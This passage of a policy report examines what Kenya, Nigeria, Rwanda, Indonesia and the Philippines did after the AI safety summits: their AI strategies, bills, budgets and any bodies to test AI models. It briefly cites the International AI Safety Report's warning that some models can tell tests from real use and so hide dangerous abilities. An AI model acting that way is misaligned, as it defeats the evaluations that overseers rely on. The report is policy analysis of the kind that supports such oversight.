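When it launched the strategy in late March 2025, the government said carrying it out would cost at least 152 billion Kenyan shillings by 2030. Citizen Digital's *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget* reports that digital infrastructure would need half of this, which would leave about Sh76 billion for data, research, training, governance, investment and ethics. The total is an estimate of what the government needs, although the headline calls it a budget.

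A year later, The Standard converted the total to about $1.18 billion and described it as a financing challenge that the government had "yet to fully resolve". It did not say how much of the total was for safety. No figure has been found for the amount already funded or for the institute.

The foreign money mentioned in the strategy and the press is for other things. The strategy cites a $1 billion commitment by Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company, to green infrastructure and local language models. That nearly equals the cost of the whole strategy, but it is a corporate investment that the ministry could hardly spend on auditors. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced another $1 billion for AI projects across Africa, with no fixed share for Kenya in The Standard's account. Michie told the newspaper that the Emirati money would help Kenya most if it paid for computing,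 cloud capacity and the use of AI in public services. Cheaper computing would also help a testing team.

The strategy also proposes a domestic innovation fund, which would draw on the National Research Fund to give grants for AI development. The strategy would measure the fund's progress by the share of research money that goes to the Kenyan AI sector. Safety researchers might be able to apply, but the strategy sets nothing aside for them.

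The institute need not cost much. The American institute had $10 million in its early days, less than 1% of the estimated cost of Kenya's strategy. The government might still struggle to raise that much, especially every year, but the cost of a small testing body can't explain why the plan doesn't budget for one.

Kenya released an implementation roadmap with five strategic priorities on 31 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. *Real test lies ahead for Kenya’s new AI roadmap*, an opinion piece in Nation, reports that the roadmap was developed under the ICT ministry and covers the use of AI in public services and important parts of the economy by 2030. It lists power generation, skills, data and trust as the keys to success. Trust could include safety testing, but no budget or start date for the institute was found in connection with the roadmap.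 The Sh152 billion estimate predates the roadmap by nine months, so it is not evidence that the roadmap brought new money.

### The Artificial Intelligence Bill

The strategy proposes starting with a "soft" regulatory framework, followed by an AI act "as AI matures in Kenya". At the launch, however, the ICT minister, William Kabogo, promised to send Parliament a bill within four months, Citizen Digital reported. The bill now before the Senate appeared almost eleven months after the launch, and its sponsor is a senator, Karen Nyamu.

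Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill was published on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading on 2 April, according to the Parliament of Kenya's digest, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). The bill would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, funded by the National Assembly, grants and other income. The Public Service Commission would shortlist three candidates, and the President would nominate one for Parliament's approval. The commissioner would need a relevant master's degree and at least ten years' experience, and would serve a five-year term, renewable once. The office is supposed to be independent, but the President could remove the commissioner on the minister's recommendation for incompetence, misconduct or other specified grounds.

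The commissioner would sort AI systems into four classes:

| Risk class | What it covers | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Systems that pose severe threats | Using one is an offence, apart from exceptions set by regulation |
| High | Systems used in critical sectors, including health, education, farming, finance, security, employment and public administration | Risk and human rights assessments before use, and entry in a public register |
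| Limited | Systems with moderate risks | General duties such as disclosure |
| Minimal | Systems with negligible risks | General duties such as disclosure |

Companies and public bodies that supply or use high-risk systems would do most of the testing. Before deployment, they would have to assess the risks and the effects on human rights, reduce the risks they found, and keep records of data and design. The commissioner would review the assessments of public-sector systems. A bank's credit-scoring model would therefore need an assessment, but the digest includes no requirement for the commissioner to review it before deployment.

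The office would also conduct risk assessments, audit systems for conformity, monitor products already on the market and run sandboxes. It could inspect premises and systems, summon witnesses and demand information from AI providers, powers that Britain's institute lacks. If Kenya's office hired people able to run evaluations, it could combine the technical work of a safety institute with the authority of a regulator.

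Hiring them might be difficult. The office would also handle complaints, advise county governments, write guidelines on job losses and run AI literacy programmes across the country. Evaluation could easily get less attention than these more visible tasks. The digest does not mention the risk and safety institute, so it's unclear whether the office would replace it, host it or work alongside it.

The bill classes a system as high-risk according to the sector in which it is used, which suits a country mainly concerned with deployment risk. A general chatbot would become high-risk when a hospital used it, but the digest contains no class for a model that is dangerous because of what it can do. The bill would go some way towards the risk frameworks that Kenya endorsed at Seoul, though it was evidently not written with frontier models in mind.

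The bill's main influences seem to be European and domestic. Its four classes have the same names as those in the EU's AI Act, and its definition of AI closely follows the wording of Kenya's own strategy. According to the digest, the background to the bill is worries about originality in academic and creative work, lost jobs and use by minors. The digest mentions no summit, only a general aim of aligning Kenya with international standards.

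The maximum penalty for deploying a high-risk system without an assessment is a fine of Sh5 million, two years in prison, or both. The fine is about $39,000 at The Standard's exchange rate, which would hurt a Nairobi start-up much more than a foreign developer. The reporting requirements might matter more than the penalties. The commissioner would have to report every year on the risk assessments conducted, and the minister would have to put the report before Parliament within 14 days. This would give outsiders a regular account of the office's work, even if it didn't include full test results.

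All this depends on the bill becoming law. Digital Policy Alert lists it as under deliberation, with no known progress beyond the first reading. The National Assembly would have to pass it too, and the minister would then have to write regulations for assessments and audits before testing could begin. An earlier proposal, the Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill of 2023, never got past a draft. According to the Government of Kenya, it lacked meaningful support from government, regulators, companies and civil society. Nyamu's bill has gone further, but without the ministry's backing it could also stall.

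### Standards and the draft policy

The Kenya Bureau of Standards released a draft code of practice for AI on 8 April 2024, almost a year before the strategy came out. The code was intended to protect citizens' rights while systems are being developed, and the bureau released it with proposals for several supporting standards. It was still a draft when the strategy came out. It would take effect only after the government finalised it and published it as a legal notice, and no such notice was found.

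The draft appeared five months after Bletchley and a month before Seoul. Bletchley could have had some influence on it, but the timing is weak evidence that it did, because standards bodies usually work slowly. The strategy also does not attribute the code to any summit.

The bureau would be a natural choice to run the conformity assessments in objective 5.2, and perhaps to host the institute. Yet the strategy's stakeholder map lists the bureau and other regulators as having high influence and low interest, to be kept informed, while researchers and developers "must be involved". The bureau had a representative on the working group, but Nyamu's bill would give it no seat on the commissioner's advisory committee.

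The national AI policy has also moved slowly. In September 2026, eighteen months after the strategy called for such a policy, The Standard reported that the draft was at the validation stage, citing remarks by Emmanuel Kata of the government's ICT Security Directorate at a Daystar University meeting. Public consultation would begin once the ministry's two most senior office-holders had approved the draft, and the government hoped to have a policy later in the year. We found no adopted policy.

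The meeting itself is some evidence that the summits had influence. Its organisers arranged a presentation of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which exists because of Bletchley, and the report's lead writer, Carina Prunkl, took part. The British High Commissioner spoke about the two countries' partnership on AI safety. An official involved in Kenya's policy therefore had direct access to the report's findings, including the warning that some models can distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss dangerous abilities. But the government already had a draft by then, and no version is public, so it is unclear whether the report changed anything in it. Kata argued for governance that kept pace with the threats from AI, which is compatible with an institute but doesn't require one.

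### The agreements of September 2026

Kenya's diplomacy on AI safety moved faster than its domestic work. On 17 September Capital FM reported that Kenya was working with Australia, the United Kingdom and other countries on a declaration on AI safety cooperation. Thigo linked the subject to earlier talks between President William Ruto and President Emmanuel Macron of France, which had covered protecting children from AI risks. The report did not include the declaration's text, date or cost.

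Four days later Ruto joined leaders and representatives of 20 countries in calling for stronger international oversight of advanced AI. Radio Generation's *Kenya, Anthropic deepen responsible AI collaboration* (2026) quotes their statement that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Australia's prime minister signed too, but it is unclear whether this was the declaration Thigo had in mind. South Africa's president also signed, although South Africa had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

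On 22 September, Kenya signed the agreement most relevant to testing, a joint declaration with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. KBC reports that it covers skills, research, public services, education, healthcare, and AI safety and evaluation. The two sides plan to develop projects with Kenyan institutions, test applications and expand the ones that work. They also want to improve Kenya's ability to take part in evaluating new AI systems. However, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they announced no funding, computing power or timetable.

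If the agreement gave Kenyan testers access to models, computing and engineers, it could help with what they had lacked in the joint exercises. But "testing applications" might only mean trying out a health or education tool before a wider launch. That would be useful, but it is not an independent evaluation of the underlying model. A Kenyan team that relied on Anthropic for training and computing would also find it harder to publish an unflattering result about Claude.

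The foreign ministry handled the declaration, while the ICT ministry is responsible for the strategy, the roadmap and the draft policy. This division may help explain why the strategy leaves out Kenya's seat in the network. It could also slow the declaration's effect on testing, because the people who negotiated the declaration do not control the plan for the institute.

Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic, one of the people credited with advancing the agreement, was the first director of the American AI safety institute and led it when the United States brought Kenya into the network. The British and Australian partners in the planned declaration also belong to the network. Contacts made through the summits and the network quite plausibly helped Kenya reach these agreements. So far they have led to further declarations but no known funding for a testing team in Kenya.

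### Kenya against the four checks

Kenya does not pass the check on a mandated body because its strategy is not binding and its bill is not law. The strategy also weakens Adan and colleagues' unsourced account of a permanent "Kenya AISI". It was published between Kenya's two joint exercises and describes a national institute as still to be developed. "Kenya AISI" was probably a name for the country's team in the network. An official order issued before the strategy could still prove otherwise, but none was found.

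The strategy as a whole has a cost estimate, but the institute has no known budget, director or evaluators. Kenya's only published safety tests are still its contributions to the network's exercises. The bill could eventually lead to more tests, which would probably focus on deployment risk.

The link to the summits is strongest for the idea of an institute, because the strategy associates such bodies with Bletchley. It is weaker for the standards and the bill, which have clear domestic, African and European sources. The draft policy is the next document that could change this assessment. If the published version gave the institute a host and a budget, and cited Kenya's work in the network as the reason, Kenya would come much closer to passing the first two checks, and there would be far better evidence that the summits had contributed.

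## Nigeria and Rwanda

The ministers Nigeria and Rwanda sent to Bletchley were already working on AI policy at home. 'Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's communications minister, had said in August 2023 that he planned a national AI strategy, and his predecessor had already started one. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's ICT minister, had a national AI policy that the cabinet had approved that April. Much of the two governments' work after signing continued these earlier plans. Neither country belongs to the International Network, where Kenya did its testing, so any published tests would have to come from their own institutions.

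### Nigeria's AI centre and strategy

Nigeria opened a public AI centre three years before the Bletchley summit. The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR) says it opened in Abuja on 13 November 2020. It belongs to NITDA, the federal information technology agency, and its job is to promote research on new technologies and their practical use in Nigeria. At the opening, the minister at the time, Isa Pantami, spoke of "regulatory sandbox frameworks for testing technology in a controlled environment", Viewpoint Nigeria reported. A sandbox is quite different from a team that evaluates models, but Nigeria did not get the idea of testing under state supervision from the summits.

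In October 2023, a few weeks before Bletchley, the government also launched a research grant scheme for 45 start-ups and researchers. At the summit, Tijani spoke of "the need to ensure the safe ethical and inclusive development of this phenomenon". This remark is the closest thing in Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’* to a statement of what Nigeria had committed to. Nairametrics' *Nigeria, 27 other countries sign ‘Bletchley Declaration’ on AI safety* quotes the British prime minister and spokespeople for France and South Korea, but no Nigerian. I found no statement by a Nigerian minister naming a duty that came with the signature, which is unsurprising given how little the declaration required.

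About 120 Nigerian experts drafted the national strategy at a workshop from 15 to 18 April 2024. The government launched it in Lagos a year later (Ozibo, 2025, *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*), and Digital Policy Alert dates the published text to 19 September 2025. The strategy's formal status is still a little unclear, because Digital Policy Alert lists it as adopted, but Techeconomy's *Tijani* (2026) reported in March 2026 that final approval was expected from the National Assembly.

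*Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), lists the governance proposals in the 2024 version of Nigeria's AI strategy, including a regulatory body for AI and a framework for managing its risks. A regulator could employ people to test models, but creating one requires a law, and the strategy is only a plan.

The government has created one new federal body since Bletchley, a National AI Trust. According to Digital Policy Alert, the ministry announced the cabinet's approval of the Trust on 4 February 2025 and said it would consist of ten experts. Its task is to give strategic guidance on AI development, investment and responsible adoption, so it is an advisory council and does not meet the first check.

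*NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026), NCAIR's official review of the strategy's first two years, is the best guide to what else exists. It describes training schemes, data centres, start-ups, research papers and a feature film about AI over some 80 pages, but no federal unit that tests models. The nearest equivalent is a Lagos State online platform where organisations can assess their own AI systems for transparency, accountability and risk. Data Science Nigeria, a non-profit, built it with support from the Gates Foundation. Self-assessment can help a careful company, but the review mentions no published results from the platform.

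The federal government has also backed N-ATLAS, an open-source language model for Nigerian languages. The state is now responsible for a model of its own, which gives it a reason for testing unrelated to foreign frontier models. The review does not describe any safety tests of N-ATLAS. Some of the skills needed for testing exist outside government. The review's appendix lists research papers from 2026 that evaluate Yoruba speech systems, including one on whether they work for visually impaired students taking computer-based exams. That study is close to a test of deployment risk, and a public body could commission more like it.

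### A bill that would make NITDA an auditor

Nigerian legislators were also proposing AI laws before Bletchley. IAPP reports that in December 2024 they combined bills introduced between 2021 and 2024, including one to create a separate AI regulator. A broader bill, the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, has advanced furthest. The communications ministry proposed it in 2024. Most of it concerns electronic contracts, digital signatures and online public services, but it also aims to create a regulatory framework for AI, with NITDA as the regulator.

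The bill would sort AI systems by risk. According to iAfrica, systems used in public administration, finance, automated decisions and surveillance would face mandatory annual audits, and developers would need a licence or registration. IAPP describes NITDA's powers as auditing compliance, accrediting AI auditors, suspending systems and imposing fines. WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026) puts the maximum fine at ₦10 million, about $7,000, or 2% of a provider's annual revenue. Only the revenue-based fine would be large enough to deter a large foreign company.

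Like the powers in Kenya's bill, these powers mostly address deployment risk. A bank's credit-scoring system, for example, would get a yearly audit. But an audit may consist largely of checking documents, and if accredited private firms did most of the work, NITDA might never need to run a model itself. NITDA would have an advantage over Kenya's proposed commissioner because it already exists and has an AI centre, but no budget for the audits has been found. The review also records that Microsoft supported AI governance training for Nigeria's data protection regulator. The training is useful, but Microsoft is an awkward source of expertise for an office that may have to examine its products.

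Reports have repeatedly described the bill as close to becoming law. allAfrica's *Nigeria Set to Lead Africa in Digital Economy, E-Governance* (2025) reported on 10 November 2025 that the president was expected to sign it that week. In January 2026 WeeTracker expected it to become law by March. A notice on a government website, NALTF's *Senate, NDPC Collaborate to Strengthen Digital Infrastructure*, described the Senate as "nearing passage" of the bill in June. In July Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, said the bill was at its third reading and would pass within weeks, according to THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). No later report that the bill was passed or signed has been found.

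Salisu said the bill was delayed because his committee had to amend it again in 2026 to bring it into line with the UN Convention against Cybercrime. So Nigerian legislators do rewrite a digital law to fit an international agreement, at least when the agreement is a treaty with specific provisions. There is no sign that anyone amended the bill to fit a summit declaration, and the declarations seem to contain no clause that would have required it.

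### Rwanda's policy, office and agency

Rwanda's cabinet approved its National AI Policy on 20 April 2023, more than six months before Bletchley. According to Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy*, the ICT ministry worked on it with the utilities regulator, a GIZ programme, Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda), and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The list of abbreviations in the Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *The National AI Policy* (2023) includes Singapore's National AI Office, so the drafters had probably looked at foreign institutions too, though at ones that promote AI.

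The policy recommended a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry within its first year. According to the OECD's summary, the office would coordinate ministries and companies, carry out the policy and "champion" responsible AI. Its "monitoring and evaluation" would cover the policy's progress, not AI models. In June 2024 a ministry official, Victor Muvunyi, told The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, that the ministry had set up an AI office.

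The cabinet had approved the plan, with a deadline close to when the office actually appeared, before any of the summits took place. The office appeared within eight months of the Bletchley signature and one month after the Seoul summit, but this timing doesn't show that Bletchley led to it.

C4IR Rwanda is the other body that might have done safety work. UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) credits it with improving Rwanda's ability to "design, test, and deploy" policy frameworks on AI and data, which means testing policies rather than AI systems. C4IR Rwanda is also part of a network run by the World Economic Forum, so Rwanda's main channel to international work on AI governance existed before the summits began.

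On 8 June 2026 Rwanda's cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) calls it the country's first institution dedicated to AI and says its purpose is to speed up AI's "development, innovation, adoption, investment, and governance". iAfrica reports that it takes over from the ministry's AI office. The New Times' *Inside the newly approved national AI agency* gives a longer description of its mandate, which includes "ethics and safety" alongside government transformation, research, skills, industry growth, commercialisation and international engagement.

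Ingabire argued for the agency mainly on economic grounds. She said countries were competing ever harder for computing, talent and investment, and that early movers would get the industries and well-paid jobs. She also wanted AI to be "shaped around Rwandan realities", which could justify testing models in Kinyarwanda, the national language, although she did not mention testing.

The cabinet left the agency's governance, staffing and funding to later rules, according to CAPMAD's *Rwanda creates National AI Agency to steer its digital strategy*. On 27 October President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials to lead operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships. allAfrica reports that the new chief operations officer, Olivier Twagirayezu, had run the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, a programme for getting AI products into wider use. None of the three posts is for safety. The agency may still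 hire a safety team, but these appointments suggest that its priority is deployment.

### Should Rwanda train people before it writes rules?

Ingabire has said that about 70% of the 2023 policy concerned skills. *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance*, a November 2026 opinion piece in allAfrica, argues that Rwanda was right to train people first, because a regulator who cannot interpret a risk assessment, or work out why a model behaved as it did, cannot enforce a principle such as fairness. On this view, a safety institute founded in 2024 would have had no qualified staff.

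Qualified people are scarce. In another opinion piece on allAfrica, the head of AI at a small software company says he looked in Kigali for someone who could adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda and found two people, both fully booked for the year. He admits that his company would profit from a larger pool of engineers. He also says that good engineers can earn as much in a month from a Berlin employer as in a quarter from a local contract. A testing team would need much the same people and would have to compete with Berlin employers while paying public salaries.

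In July 2026 the cabinet approved a Rwanda Institute of Computing, which would offer advanced degrees in AI and cybersecurity. KT Press's *University of Rwanda Launches AI Degree Program* (2026) gave September as the institute's opening date. Even if it opened on time, it won't produce graduates for a few years.

But training alone does not create a duty to test anything, as the piece defending the skills-first approach concedes. The policy's ethical principles are not law. Dealers in Rwanda already sell cars with self-driving features that nobody has certified for local roads, and the law does not make clear who would be liable if an owner switched them on. The piece calls for an AI act that would require continuous risk assessment and let the agency enforce it, and criticises the agency's mandate for favouring promotion over enforcement. That criticism is less relevant to a safety institute,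 which does not need enforcement powers. The Rwandan agency lacks an explicit instruction to test AI systems.

### The Kigali summit of April 2025

Kagame opened the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali on 3 April 2025, less than two months after the Paris summit. The Kigali summit produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which KT Press' *Rwanda's AI ambition takes shape as Cabinet approves new agency* (2026) treats as part of the background to the new agency. According to a headline in ITEdgeNews, the summit also backed a $60 billion fund, the figure that attracted the most attention. No record has turned up of any payment from the fund to a testing body in either country.

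The Kigali declaration explains the Rwandan agency at least as well as the Bletchley declaration does. The cabinet approved the agency 14 months after Kigali and 31 months after Bletchley, and the agency's economic purpose is much closer to Kigali's focus on investment in Africa than to Bletchley's focus on frontier risks. The Kigali explanation also fits the background of one of the people involved, Twagirayezu, who before the Scaling Hub spent five years at Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital development. Smart Africa also set up the Africa AI Council, a group of 15 advisers that includes a Nigerian. This does not prove that the Kigali declaration led to the agency, because Rwanda might have hosted the summit and founded the agency for the same reason, its long-standing wish to be Africa's AI hub.

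### Money for AI and money for testing

Both countries have attracted money for AI since 2023, but almost all of it is for training people, building data centres or helping companies grow. The Nigerian figures below come from NCAIR's review.

| Purpose | Nigeria | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | €45 million from the EU; ₦3 billion from Google.org, partly for online safety; ₦1 billion from the Airtel Africa Foundation | New computing institute, no sum found |
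| Computing power | $250 million data centre by Kasi Cloud; $235 million by MTN; $22 million by Equinix | No separate sum found |
| Start-ups and wider use of AI | $7.5 million AI Scaling Hub with the Gates Foundation; ₦100 million fund with Google | AI Scaling Hub, about Rwf25 billion from the Gates Foundation and others |
| Research | ₦12 billion from the federal government for six research clusters | No separate sum found |
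| Ethics and governance | $1.5 million from Luminate for the Nigeria AI Collective | No separate sum found |
| Testing AI models | None found | None found |

The review puts total commitments in Nigeria at more than $1.85 billion. More than $1.6 billion of that is for data centres and most of the rest is venture capital, so the total is a poor guide to what the state could spend on safety. Luminate, a foundation, gave $1.5 million to a network of non-profits and a business school for work on ethics, research and training. Google.org's "digital safety" money is for protecting young people and institutions online, and neither it nor Luminate's money funds model evaluation.

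The ₦12 billion for Nigeria's six federal research clusters is about $8 million at WeeTracker's exchange rate, not far below the American institute's early budget. The clusters are to employ up to 36 professors and more than 200 researchers. If the government had wanted a small evaluation group, it could have made one of the clusters responsible for it, and still could.

Rwanda has less to spend. The New Times reported in 2023 that the AI policy would need $76.5 million over five years, of which at least $1.2 million was already funded or budgeted. Condia described the full $76.5 million as "earmarked", apparently mistaking the estimate for a budget. When the cabinet approved the agency in 2026, ITEdgeNews put Rwanda's AI funding at $17 million. This is probably the Scaling Hub's Rwf25 billion converted to dollars rather than additional money, and none of it is known to be for the agency.

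Nigeria and Rwanda each set up a Scaling Hub with a similar purpose, apparently because the same foundation offered to fund both. No funder made a comparable offer for safety testing.

### What the governments wrote about the summits

NCAIR's review of the Nigerian strategy says Nigeria worked with France on inclusive and development-focused AI at the Paris summit. It also mentions a Nigerian showcase at the India summit and lists Nigeria's role in the *International AI Safety Report* as an achievement. It does not mention Bletchley or Seoul. Bletchley took place before the period under review, but the review includes the research grants, which were also launched before that period. Seoul came a month after the drafting workshop. NCAIR was trying to show Nigeria's international standing and evidently did not consider these two signatures part of it.

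The published strategy gives a similar impression. None of the works numbered 30 to 73 in the reference list of NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) is a summit text, though the drafters looked up many of them in June 2024, a few weeks after the Seoul summit. These works include the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards institute, and a McKinsey page on AI risk. The strategy's roughly 150 contributors came mainly from universities, Nigerian companies and foreign technology firms such as Google, Huawei and Microsoft. One came from C4IR Rwanda, and none is listed under an AI safety institute.

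The personal links between the summits and domestic policy are stronger in Nigeria than in Kenya. The strategy credits its "conceptualisation" to Tijani, who spoke at Bletchley, and its "modelling" to Olubunmi Ajala, Nigeria's nominee to the safety report's panel and by then the director of NCAIR. Both therefore had direct contact with the summits while working on the strategy. But Tijani had announced the strategy before he went to Bletchley, and two years later it has not produced the kind of body that Britain was promoting.

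No official document found so far connects Rwanda's AI office or the agency with the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris summits. The policy predates the summits, so it could not have cited them. Its plan for the office's international work names the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and two UN bodies, the ITU and UNESCO. Crystal Rugege, Rwanda's nominee to the panel, runs the centre that had already helped write the policy. She is an example of the selection effect, since the summit process gave a role to someone whose organisation was working on AI governance anyway.

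### Applying the four checks

Rwanda comes closest of the three African signatories to having a mandated body. It has a cabinet decision, a named agency and a mandate that, according to The New Times, includes safety. This is at best a partial pass, because the government has yet to publish the rules that will determine whether the mandate covers studying AI's risks. Nigeria does not pass, because NCAIR's public mandate is for research and innovation, and NITDA will have auditing powers only if the bill becomes law.

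Rwanda's agency has three senior officials but no published budget or known evaluators. Nigeria has a functioning AI centre and a large pool of researchers, but no known budget or team for testing. Neither country passes the check on published tests. Nigerian academics come closest because they have evaluated speech systems, but not for a public safety body.

The evidence of a link to the summits is weak for both countries. Rwanda's AI office followed a plan that predates Bletchley, and Rwanda's agency has a stated economic purpose. Nigeria's strategy was already on the minister's agenda, and the foreign text known to have changed Nigeria's main bill is a cybercrime treaty. The *International AI Safety Report* is the only product of Bletchley in which both governments clearly took part.

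## Indonesia and the Philippines

Since Bletchley, Indonesia and the Philippines have worked mainly on rules for using AI, which might, for example, require a website to label deepfakes. To examine for itself how a model behaves, a public body needs evaluators, computing power and access to the model. A regulator that only collects forms from companies cannot check their answers.

### Indonesia's ethics circular

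Indonesia already had a national AI strategy, which the OECD lists as running from 2020 to 2045. At Bletchley, the deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, stressed the ethical use of AI. The national news agency Antara (2023) reported that he warned of faulty algorithms, human bias, deepfakes, phishing and copyright problems. Most of these are deployment risks.

The communications ministry issued Circular 9, on AI ethics, on 19 December 2023, less than seven weeks after the Bletchley summit. But on 21 November, Nezar was already describing the circular as the result of talks with companies, academics, researchers and UNESCO, according to VOI's *Following the Footsteps of Other Countries*. Those talks probably began before the summit, since 19 days would have been a short time to hold them all. Nezar also said the government was using UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI as its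 reference.

The circular gives guidance to companies that program AI and operators of public and private electronic systems. InfoKomputer's *Kominfo sebut surat edaran tata kelola AI jadi pelengkap UU ITE PDP* reported that Nezar called it "soft regulation" and said it could become a basis for stronger rules. The circular fits the Bletchley Declaration's request for risk-based policies, but its stated model is UNESCO's text.

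### Rules awaiting the president's signature

In 2025 the ministry turned to a more detailed plan, a national AI roadmap. Its priorities for carrying out the 2020 strategy include ethics, talent, infrastructure and research, according to the OECD's *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026). The ministry prepared two presidential regulations to give the plan legal force, one for the roadmap and one for AI ethics.

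The government first wanted the rules in force in 2025, then moved the date to early 2026, The Jakarta Post's *AI rules pushed to 2026 as govt charts next move* (2025) reported. On 27 July 2026 the ministry announced that it had finished drafting. Nezar said the next day that other ministries had completed their review and the text was waiting for presidential approval. He also said a dedicated AI law would follow, according to MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026). No report has been found that President Prabowo Subianto has signed the text. CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reported that in November the ministry was preparing further rules with the national cyber agency, BSSN, in response to cyberattacks by AI agents.

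The best guide to the drafts is a pair of notes by Fitrianggraeni and Putri of the Indonesian law firm Anggraeni and Partners, though the ministry may have changed the text since. Article 9 of the roadmap draft would create a task force under the communications minister to "monitor, evaluate, and synchronize" the roadmap. Monitoring here means evaluating a policy's progress, as it did in Rwanda's plan for its AI office. The task force would also align national technical standards for AI, mainly so that government institutions can exchange data securely.

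The ethics draft would sort uses of AI into unacceptable, high and low risk. Its most concrete provision is a compulsory self-assessment. Developers, data providers and others in each sector would regularly complete a questionnaire for the relevant ministry or agency on how they detect bias, how transparent their systems' decisions are, and how well they protect privacy. This is a rule on how AI is used. A hospital could describe its bias checks in detail, but the official reading the form would have no independent evidence of how the hospital's diagnostic system treated patients.

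The draft mentions stress testing and incident reports. It makes companies and supervisory authorities jointly responsible for identifying threats and putting such safeguards in place, so the state would have some part in assessing risk. But Fitrianggraeni and Putri name no agency that would run tests itself.

Nezar has since said that high-risk systems would need a risk assessment from the design stage, and that algorithms affecting the public must be explainable and open to audit, according to JawaPos' *AI Kini Bisa Bertindak Sendiri, Komdigi Siapkan Aturan Baru untuk Cegah Risiko* (2026). That could create demand for skilled auditors, but it might not create much, because Irma Handayani, the official in charge of the roadmap regulation, in April described both drafts as mainly guidelines and a way to coordinate government agencies. JPNN's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres Peta Jalan dan Etika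 AI* reported her remarks, including her admission that Indonesia still had no rules specific to AI.

### Who could test a model in Indonesia

There is no known Indonesian AI safety institute, whereas India has announced one. The nearest candidate is the Indonesia AI Center of Excellence, which the ministry launched on 11 July 2025 with the American technology companies Nvidia and Cisco. According to The Jakarta Post's *Slow regulation raises concerns over Indonesia's AI push* (2025), Nezar said the centre would work towards ethical audits and common safety measures. It is also supposed to award scholarships, certify workers, promote research and attract money for important projects, so audits could easily become its lowest priority. Nvidia's role might also make audits awkward, since the company earns more when more people use AI.

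In October 2026, Indonesia's internet domain registry, PANDI, announced an AI Security Incident Response Team, which will collect complaints, advise people harmed by AI and give them a way to report incidents. Okezone's *Tingkatkan Peran Jaga Ketahanan Digital, PANDI Inisiasi AI SIRT* (2026) reports that PANDI is building the team with ID-CERT, a computer security response group led by an academic from the Bandung Institute of Technology. The team's records could eventually help people design tests by showing which deployment risks Indonesians face, but the team will mostly deal with harm after it happens. The idea came from a working group at PANDI's own research institute, so the team is not evidence of a government mandate.

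Indonesia also has local models to examine. The technology company GoTo launched a 27-billion-parameter language model in October 2026. One of the two models in the International Network's language exercise was the same size. A small Indonesian team could probably test GoTo's model if the company gave them access.

The money on offer is for investment rather than safety testing. The roadmap draft proposes a Sovereign AI Fund and other investment schemes under Danantara, the state investment agency. Fitrianggraeni and Putri give no amount for the fund and mention no share for testing. JawaPos' *Komdigi Buka Peluang Investasi AI, GoTo dan Telkomsel Sudah Kembangkan Teknologi Ini* (2026) reported in December that Danantara and foreign partners are also looking at joint investments in data centres, networks and AI technology.

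The draft would also bring AI into government programmes, including a free meals scheme worth about $15 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Indonesia plans AI integration across major government programmes*. That sum is the value of the whole meals scheme, not the budget for AI. A government that relied on AI to run such a large programme would have a strong practical reason to test the systems it bought, with or without a summit declaration.

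### The Philippine strategy, research centre and bills

The Philippines also had plans for AI before Bletchley, including a 2021 roadmap from the trade department. The department of information and communications technology (DICT) represented the country at the summit. Its undersecretary, Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, said DICT was eager to help develop "coherent and clear standards and metrics" and to undertake research, according to the UK government's *PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador* (2023). Nezar's reported remarks at Bletchley were less related to testing. The DICT secretary, Ivan John Uy, also attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul. *DICT Philippines participates in AI Seoul Summit* (Batapa-Sigue, 2024) presented that meeting as building on Bletchley.

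Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. approved a national AI strategy on 20 May 2025. He emphasised finding the uses of AI that would do most to solve the country's own problems, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. approves national AI strategy*. Nine months later the government launched a state research centre, the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation, according to a notice from the science department's technology institute (DOST-ASTI, *Launch of the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation*, 2026).

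The centre may be the most sensible home for a Philippine testing team, but it has no known mandate to test models. At least one researcher at the technology institute is interested in the subject. Brookings (2025), an American think tank, lists Elmer Peramo, a senior research specialist at the institute, as a contributor to a report with AI Safety Asia.

Members of the Philippine Congress have proposed two kinds of AI authority. Senate Bill 852 and five House bills would create a Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence, according to MEXC's *What is the proposed Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), a repost of a news explainer. Under House Bill 13, one of the five, the council and other bodies would oversee AI development and deal with job losses. House Bill 57 would instead put a Bureau of Artificial Intelligence Systems inside DICT. A permanent bureau could hire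 evaluators more easily than a council of busy officials. But Policy Observatory's *HB-00057* (2025), a summary of the bill, describes the bureau's purpose as governing the ethical development and use of AI, with no mention of testing models.

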